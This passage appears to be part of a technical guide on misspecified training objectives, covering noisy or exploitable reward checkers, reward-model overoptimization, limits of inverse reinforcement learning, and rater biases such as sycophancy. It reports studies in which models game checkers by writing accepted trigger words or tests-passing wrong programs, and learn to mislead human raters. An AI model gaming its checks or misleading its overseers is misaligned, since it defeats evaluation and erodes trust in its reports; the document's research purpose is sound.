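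Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, whatever else the answers contain. A correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by an average of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is the factor by which misrecorded yes-or-no outcomes shrink differences in probability. As long as J is positive, correct answers still receive the highest reward on average, and the errors mainly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which makes J 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed. In a different study, reversing the reward for 10 per cent of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

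A checker error that the model can trigger is more dangerous because it changes which answer earns the most. For example, a checker might reject 10 per cent of correct answers but accept anything containing a certain keyword. A model that always answers correctly then earns 0.9 on average, while one that always writes the keyword earns 1. Training therefore favours writing the keyword, and greater capacity doesn't change that. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

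The model must also find the trigger. If training samples 512 answers at each step, a trigger that the model writes once in 10,000 answers appears about every 20 steps, giving training many chances to reinforce it. A trigger that it writes once in 10 million answers appears about every 20,000 steps, so it may never appear in training. A more capable model may write some triggers much more often. In one audit, a single attempt produced a known-incorrect program that passed the tests on 18.4 per cent of software tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5 per cent. In another study, a checker without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's.

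Size alone doesn't predict exploitation, though. In one experiment, researchers first trained models on examples that included a little cheating. Two Qwen models then began to exploit the checker, but a Llama model of similar size resisted. Gupta and Joshi also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, and that few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. There is therefore little evidence about much larger systems.

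Some systematic errors stay fairly harmless because the model can't learn a strategy for exploiting them. Weak unit tests for a set of short programming tasks raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new tasks hardly changed, and the number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of robustness used random errors, whereas a real test suite's errors persist on particular tasks. It also cites a limit on sampling programs until one passes the tests. If 10 per cent of a model's programs are correct and another 5 per cent are wrong but pass, the first program to pass is correct only two-thirds of the time, however many the developers sample.

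Wrong answer keys fall between these cases. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models coped well when up to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70 per cent wrong, but Llama models got worse once at least half were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama fitted the wrong answers in mathematics almost as quickly as the correct ones, so stopping training early would not have let it learn only the correct ones. Further pretraining on mathematics, followed by training on worked solutions, let a small Llama model improve even with 70 per cent of the answers wrong. Its architecture and number of parameters stayed the same, so a model's earlier training can matter as much as the size of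 its class.

### Choosing whether to add capacity

The next table gives the likely effect of a larger model on errors measured against the intended function, assuming enough data and adequate optimization.

| Situation | Likely effect of more capacity | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is classification-calibrated and the labels are right, but the class is small | Narrows the gap | Enlarge the class |
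| Labels flip equally often in both directions, less than half the time | Narrows the gap, but needs more data | Enlarge the class and collect more examples |
| Labels flip mostly in one direction, at the same rate for everyone | Improves the ranking but fixes the wrong threshold more firmly | Enlarge the class and move the threshold |
| Error rates differ between groups of cases | May widen the gap, because the model learns the difference | Estimate the rates for each group first |
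| The small class can express the intended function but not the label error | Widens the gap | Keep the small class until the labels improve |
| The larger class adds parts of both the intended function and the label error | Depends on which part is larger | Compare both models on a few trusted labels |
| A pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels | Narrows the gap if the larger model knows more, but long training can undo this | Stop when accuracy on trusted labels peaks |
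| An automatic checker makes random errors and J is well above zero | Usually narrows the gap, more slowly than with a perfect checker | Continue, and track accuracy with a better checker |
| An automatic checker makes errors that a model can trigger | Widens the gap once the model finds the trigger | Fix the checker before training a more capable model |

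## Trace errors when one learned model supplies another's objective

Developers often train one model to supply the objective for another. In RLHF, the reward model does this for the policy, the model that writes the answers. If the reward model's class is too small to express what people value, the policy gets a wrong training target. A team that examines only the policy may then blame the labels, even though the labels are right.

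### A reward that cannot bend

Suppose an answer of length l is worth l − l²/4 to its reader, because longer answers contain more information but take longer to read. The value peaks at l = 2 and is negative beyond l = 4. Raters accurately score many answers with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the developers fit a linear reward to these scores with squared loss. On this interval, the variance of l and the covariance of l with l² are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The fitted reward is 0.04 + 0.75l.

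| Length | True value | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.04 |
| 10 | −15 | 7.54 |

The usual checks would find nothing wrong. Between 0 and 1, the linear reward explains 99.3 per cent of the variation in true value and ranks every pair of answers correctly. But it has no maximum, so a policy that trains on it lengthens its answers without limit. A more capable policy would only write longer ones. (A policy that couldn't write answers longer than 2 would stop at the best length, so its own limits would happen to cancel the fault in the reward.)

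A quadratic reward class contains the true value, so with enough data the policy stops at l = 2. That may take a lot of data, because the raters saw no answers longer than 1. With 1,000 scores, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.3, the estimated coefficient on l² has a standard error of about 0.13, while the true coefficient is −0.25. If the estimate is off by one standard error, the peak moves to about 1.5 or 3.6. In about one sample in 40, the fitted curve bends upwards and the answers again lengthen without limit. Spreading the same 1,000 scores over lengths from 0 to 3 would divide the standard error by nine.

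The quadratic class doesn't help if the raters always prefer longer answers. If their scores average l, the best quadratic fit is l, which has no maximum either. If the bias is milder and the scores average l − l²/4 + bl, the policy stops at a length of 2 + 2b, where the answer's true value is 1 − b². The policy therefore loses about 6 per cent of the achievable value when b = 0.25 and all of it when b = 1.

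| Fault | Error in the reward model | Error in the policy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward class is too small | Class misspecification | Target misspecification | A richer reward class |
| Raters scored too few answers, or too narrow a range | Finite-sample error | Target misspecification | Scores for answers like the policy's |
| Raters prefer longer answers | Target misspecification | Target misspecification | Better labels |
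| The policy can't write good answers | None | Class misspecification | A larger policy |

Developers can identify the fault in the reward model by asking the original raters to score some of the policy's longest answers. If the raters score them low and the reward model scores them high, the model class or the range of training data is at fault. If the raters also score them high but careful reviewers don't, the labels are at fault.

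### Inferring goals from behaviour

Developers can try to infer what people want from what they do instead of asking for scores. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for the reward function that best explains someone's actions, and an AI system can use that function as its objective. The method requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. Most researchers assume that people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often than worse ones. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward is wrong, and any system that uses it has the wrong objective.

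Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe several ways this can happen. The model may assume people have options they don't have and, when people never take those options, infer that they dislike them. It may also assume people know things they don't. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. What counts as an action is also contentious. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may not reveal anything about the pilot's values.

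Their main example is procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. Suppose the work is worth −1 to her, finishing is worth 3, and she halves the value of everything after today. Working today is then worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, but planning to work tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when the only alternative is not to finish. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so an algorithm that assumes rationality treats her waiting as evidence that finishing is worth less than 1.

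Steinhardt and Evans simulated such a case. After Alice had waited six days, a model that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. A model that also allowed for people giving too much weight to the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

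Better prediction doesn't reliably lead to the right reward. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would bring the model's accuracy below 99 per cent.

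A richer behavioural model fixed the procrastination example, but Paul Christiano argues that enough data and a rich enough model would not always work. In his "easy goal inference problem", we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

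Christiano's reason is that the table already predicts the person perfectly, so greater accuracy can't help. A system can use the table to imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it must identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and accurate predictions don't show which those are. He thinks describing human error would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. A simple model of error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but probably not for designing a city.

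### Preferences and irrationality fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every behaviour π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

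Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a system does knowing only the person's behaviour, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of what they would do.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

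- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Once π is known, a short program can construct each pair, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π. Simplicity also barely distinguishes a sensible explanation from its opposite. Someone who takes an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and be planning well, or may want to get wet and be planning as badly as possible, and the second description needs only two more minus signs than the first.

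This argument is weaker than the theorem about behaviour. It shows that the absurd pairs are within some constant of the simplest pair, so the sensible pair could still be simpler than they are. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program length halves the probability, so an advantage of just 20 bits would make the sensible pair about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd pairs are simpler, because a sensible account has to specify the size of every human bias. For instance, it would have to specify that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But they offer this as a conjecture, and it depends on what people would accept as a sensible account.

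Critics also point out that the argument seems to apply to physics, where one could trade laws of nature against initial conditions in the same way. If so, the result may show a general limit of simplicity as a guide, with human preferences as one case.

Most researchers have responded by adding assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and assumes that a person plans in the same way across different tasks. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily in each new situation, but not a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always acts against their own goals. The paper therefore also assumes that people are close to optimal. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrational behaviour, if modelled correctly, can reveal more about someone's goals than rational behaviour would. Wrongly assuming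 that the person is rational can be worse than learning nothing from them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and no observation can establish them. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions. That makes the problem look less hopeless in practice than the theorem suggests, but developers still have to find the shared assumptions and build them in, because more data or a larger model can't replace this step.

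### How accurate the behavioural model must be

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a nearly correct assumption often does not give a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all possible behaviours identically. A behavioural model tolerates an error if the inferred reward always stays within a chosen distance of the true one.

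For the two standard models of noisy choice, they find that each model is robust to the person's real behaviour exactly when it would predict that behaviour for some reward close to the true one. This requirement is demanding, and small deviations in behaviour can violate it. They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, arbitrarily small deviations can produce nearly the largest possible error.

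For example, suppose a nearly indifferent person appears to pick option A over option B 50.5 per cent of the time, and the model infers a slight preference for A. If the true rate is 49.5 per cent, the inferred preference is the wrong way round. The distance measure does not account for the strength of a preference, so this counts as a complete error even if the person hardly cares. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that other measures may allow weaker guarantees.

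Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is more worrying. They prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. A discount rate of 0.95 means that a reward one step later counts for 95 per cent as much. Developers are likely to get the rate somewhat wrong, because economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

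To see why, let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Adding 0.95Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to a reward doesn't affect the behaviour of someone with a discount rate of 0.95, since the additions cancel over time. An algorithm that assumes 0.95 therefore can't distinguish the original reward from the modified one. But at a rate of 0.96, the additions leave a penalty of 0.01Φ for entering each state. If Φ is 1,000 somewhere, the penalty there is 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

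A wrong model of how actions change the world causes the same problem. But a wrong estimate of how noisily people choose does no harm in the standard models, because it doesn't change the ranking of behaviours.

Developers could exclude many of these worst cases by considering only a limited set of rewards, such as those without very large values. Skalse and Abate suggest this, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward. A smaller set reduces the ambiguity but increases the risk of class misspecification.

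### Noticing that the true objective is missing

A system can sometimes detect that none of its candidate objectives is right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that learns its objective from people pushing it. The objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's height above the table. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. If the push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, the robot learns that she wants it lower. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot assumes that one of its candidate objectives is correct.

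Their solution uses the effort in the push. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and then computes

β = k ÷ [2 × (effort of actual push − effort of gentlest push)]

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and effort is the squared size of the push. For an arm with seven joints, if the actual effort is 10 and the gentlest is 9.5, β is 7. If the gentlest is only 1, β is about 0.4, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and learns less when the probability is low.

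Bobu and colleagues first recorded corrections from 12 people and confirmed that β was higher when the robot knew the relevant feature. They then tested the method with another 12 people, who corrected the arm as it carried a cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what people wanted than ordinary learning did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extends the idea to demonstrations of a whole task.

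The method depends on its own normative assumption that people don't waste effort, so the robot may ignore a clumsy push even when it concerns a feature the robot knows. When a push concerns a feature the robot lacks, the robot avoids learning the wrong lesson from it but can't work out which feature is missing.

### What omitted attributes cost

Leaving a feature out of the objective is sometimes harmless, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when the harm becomes arbitrarily large. In its model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A system optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that this resembles the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer can reward only what they can measure.

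Their example is a site that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose the site begins with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when each attribute is at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy is therefore a good guide only until the four attributes are equal.

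The loss stops at that point because of the squares. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. For the loss to grow without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require two conditions:

- For any level of value, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
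- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, fully optimizing any continuous proxy that increases with its attributes eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. If the first condition fails, some proxy escapes this guarantee. For example, suppose two attributes share a budget of 10 and the true value is their sum. Moving a unit from one to the other doesn't change the sum, so optimizing only one of them need not do any harm. The first condition holds when resources are limited and people care less about each extra unit of an attribute, as in many real trade-offs. The second is harder to judge because many things people value can't fall below zero.

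The length example has a similar structure. Its linear reward omits the growing burden on the reader's time, and that burden has no upper limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is for the system to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that improving a suitable proxy always improves the true value. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of what the proxy omits. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly, so that it always contains the attributes that would currently add the most value per unit of resources. On the recommendation site, those are revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5. The developers should then stop or change the proxy.

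Updating works only if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and lets them change its objective. If the system might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result: the process converges to the best achievable state if each new proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the system holds the others constant. But people then need to know how much every attribute matters at each step, including those they found too hard to include in the original proxy.

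## Decide whether a larger reward model will help

A reward model can train a policy toward the wrong behavior because it doesn't match the raters' labels, or because the labels don't record what people want. A larger reward model usually matches the labels better, but it can't correct them. It can also do harm if the better match leads developers to optimize the policy harder. Most experiments on reward-model size take their labels from another model, so they show only how well a larger model matches the labels it was trained on.

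### When another model supplies the labels

Tracking how a policy changes under optimization takes many labels, and human comparisons are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10 per cent for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

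They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. Both move the answers away from those of the original policy, and the KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the original policy follows these formulas:

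- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. (The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

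Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning α was nearly the same at every size, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy came from the fall in β. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Suppose α is 1 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4. The best-of-n peak rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and moves from d = 1 to d = 1.25. In reinforcement learning the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves much further, from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

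Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping, as the linear reward did in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β to mean that larger proxies score unfamiliar answers steadily better.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, while four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models capable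 of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

Later work on other methods also favours larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence on the family of methods that includes DPO, which skips the separate reward model. In that family, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges. In a fit to 16 configurations, each doubling of a judge's size added about 136 points of gold Elo, a rating based on head-to-head contests in which a 136-point lead means winning about 69 per cent of the time. For judges that reasoned before answering, the gain was 116 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge gave the best results for a 4-billion-parameter policy, so gains can continue even when the judge is larger than the policy.

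Gao and colleagues' design favours larger reward models. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and differ mainly in size, so a large proxy has a good chance of coming close to the gold function. The labels also match the true reward by construction, so the experiment measures class misspecification and finite-sample error in the reward model, with no target misspecification. Gao and colleagues call this lack of target misspecification the main limitation of their work. In practice, there is also a gap between the labels and what people intend.

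### Two different stopping points

The second gap can change how much a larger reward model helps, as an invented example shows. The gold reward, which now stands for the raters' judgement, is d(1 − bd), where b falls as the reward model gets larger. The intended reward is d(1 − (b + k)d), where k = 0.25 comes from biased labels. The gold reward peaks at d = 1/(2b), and the intended reward peaks earlier, at d = 1/(2(b + k)).

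| b | Best intended reward | Position of gold peak | Gold reward at gold peak | Intended reward at gold peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | d = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | d = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | d = 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | d = 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | d = 5 | 2.50 | −3.75 |

Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the best intended reward from 0.50 to 0.56, so the larger reward model is better if developers know when to stop optimizing. But they usually see only the raters' judgement. If they stop when that peaks, the larger model moves their stopping point from d = 2 to d = 2.5, and the intended reward falls from 0 to −0.31. With the larger model at d = 2, the intended reward would have risen from 0 to 0.20, so all of the harm comes from the extra optimization.

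With a very poor reward model, stopping at the gold peak is fairly safe, because the policy stops improving on the labels before their bias matters much. In this example, improving the reward model raises the intended reward at the gold peak until b falls to 2k, or 0.5, and lowers it after that. Even with perfect stopping, the intended reward can't exceed 1/(4k), which is 1 here, however large the reward model is. Halving k would double that limit.

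The illustration assumes that k doesn't depend on the reward model's size. If a small model can't express the raters' bias, as Gaebler and colleagues found with their rubric, k could grow with the model's size. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance, so developers would still need to know the right distance.

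### How far more comparisons go

Developers could also spend the money on more comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), by the team that proposed the sign estimator, measured the effect with newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LM Arena, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then used best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts.

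The highest gold reward each proxy achieved grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise. A formula based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but worse for the two larger ones.

The square root has a simple explanation. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers is then about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about the rest. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, even a perfect learner can choose among only about 2pM answers that it knows anything about. The KL divergence, K, sets its own limit of σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues combine the two limits and prove that

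gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The returns on data therefore shrink quickly. By their formula, repeating the gain from going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. (The log M formula gives 150 million.) Doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 would add only about 9 per cent as much as the first 300,000 did.

Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6 per cent of them. The law still held, although the fit was slightly worse. These mistakes were random and most common in close pairs, so they resemble carelessness more than bias. The gold labels again came from a model, and the researchers leave a test with human preferences to later work. They advise letting K grow in line with log(pM), because stopping earlier wastes information and going further risks overoptimization. This is good advice if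 the labels are right, but if they are biased, following it takes developers along the gold peak in the table above, except that they add data instead of enlarging the model.

### What improves with size when people supply the labels

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on one another's answers. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They measured the loss on 12 other test sets throughout training.

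- **Spotting flaws.** Some tests pair a good answer with one that contains a factual error, or that reads well but is irrelevant or incomplete. The loss fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes.
- **Recognising correct answers.** On six tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, the largest model improved on all six. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
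- **Matching subjective judgements.** These tests used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, and GPT-4's judgements. The loss soon levelled off or even rose with more training, and the largest model did no better than the middle one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the subjective results. As the models grew and trained on more data, they relied less on length and formatting, while many of the subjective labels favour long and heavily formatted answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text, the largest model beat the middle-sized one, except on GPT-4's judgements. More training still brought no improvement, and they leave the reason as an open question.

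Style can't be the whole explanation, because more training didn't help on the trained annotators' ratings either, and the adjustment hardly changed those results. StackExchange voters may want something different from chatbot users, such as a precise answer to a technical question. Further training would then bring the model closer to the wrong target for these tests, which could explain why the loss sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues also suspect a conflict of this kind. Disagreement among raters may also contribute, since no model can predict chance differences between them, but it would explain a flat loss better than a rising one.

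They also fine-tuned ordinary language models of both larger sizes, without the StackExchange training, on about 800,000 preference pairs from an open dataset. The next table gives the share of test pairs each model ranked correctly, after the adjustment for style.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness | 78.7% | 79.3% |
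| GPT-4's judgements of harmlessness | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Correct answers in mathematics (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Correct answers in mathematics (PPE) | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Good answers against well-written but wrong ones | 83.4% | 87.9% |

A reward model with ten times as many parameters scored 2 points higher on visitors' choices and 11 points higher on knowledge questions. Results on the two mathematics tests conflict, so the pattern isn't perfectly regular, but a larger reward model seems most likely to help when raters want correct answers and a small model can't identify them.

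A larger reward model can also correct bias beyond what is already in the labels. StackExchange voters prefer longer answers to some extent, but the models' choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did. Early in training, one model was right on 82 per cent of the pairs where voters chose the longer answer and 57 per cent of those where they chose the shorter one. The second figure then rose slowly while the first stayed about the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on a single dataset also often relied on superficial features more than human labellers did. More capacity and data can reduce this extra bias, but a model that reaches its training target will still favour length as much as the voters do.

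### Errors that raters share

In the illustration, k stands for a bias in the labels, and sycophancy is the best-studied example of such a bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each answer in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and uses a regression to find which predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, so the labels favour both agreement with the user and truthfulness.

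A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), suggests the problem is smaller and more uneven. It compares three datasets and accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreeing with the user was right. The size of the bias also varied between datasets, so developers need to measure it in their own. Sycophancy can also arise without preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which training on warm conversations alone made five models affirm users' false beliefs about 40 per cent more.

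Even a mild bias in raters' choices can have a large effect after optimization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimization increases or decreases sycophancy depending on whether the original policy's agreeing answers tend to receive more reward than its other answers. Suppose that 62 per cent of the time, raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the endorsing answer's reward is higher by about 0.49. Suppose also that the original policy endorses such beliefs 20 per cent of the time, and that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t × reward), where t measures the optimization pressure. The policy then endorses the false belief 29 per cent of the time at t = 1, 64 per cent at t = 4 and 93 per cent at t = 8. A larger reward model would not correct this bias, because it would estimate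 the same 0.49 more accurately.

Optimization can also make raters less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on an imperfect reward. On a question-answering task, where the reward came from a learned reward model, people's error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. On a programming task, where the reward depended on passing a couple of easy unit tests, it rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. Training had made wrong answers more convincing. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often. Developers who measure label error on the original policy's answers may underestimate it for the optimized policy, and approval from the same raters won't reveal the problem.

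Raters may also have weaker preferences than their labels suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and in 91 per cent of these trials they did not notice. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it with photographs of faces.

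The 91 per cent figure doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. The swap came after the choice, and people saw only one answer when they explained it, so many may have chosen sensibly and then forgotten the wording. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, which is a more direct warning. Model judges had a similar weakness. Thirteen of them changed their choice in a median of 91.4 per cent of trials under mild pressure from a user who preferred the other answer.

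Wu then swapped labels at random and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33 per cent. This suggests that random label errors affect larger models less, although the two models also have different architectures. Even a perfect model would show some of this fall. If 90 per cent of raters prefer an answer, flipping 19 per cent of the labels reduces the recorded share to 75 per cent and halves the log-odds, but doesn't change which answer scores higher.

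Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor warning sign. Making 10 per cent of the labels wrong lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points but reversed its preference on 11 per cent of pairs. Wrong labels on close calls did the most damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores, 40 per cent of the model's preferences reversed, compared with 23 per cent when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. Raters are probably also easiest to sway on close calls.

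*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes another source of shared error. Raters who work for long periods under stress, for example on disturbing material, may begin to favour different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. Suppose rested raters choose the validating answer 45 per cent of the time and strained raters choose it 65 per cent of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the pooled share is 55 per cent and the reward model ranks the validating answer first. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 55 per cent more precise. Raters under the same strain may agree with one another, in which case the usual agreement checks would miss the shift. The effect is still a hypothesis, for which the paper gives five predictions and a plan for testing them but no measurements.

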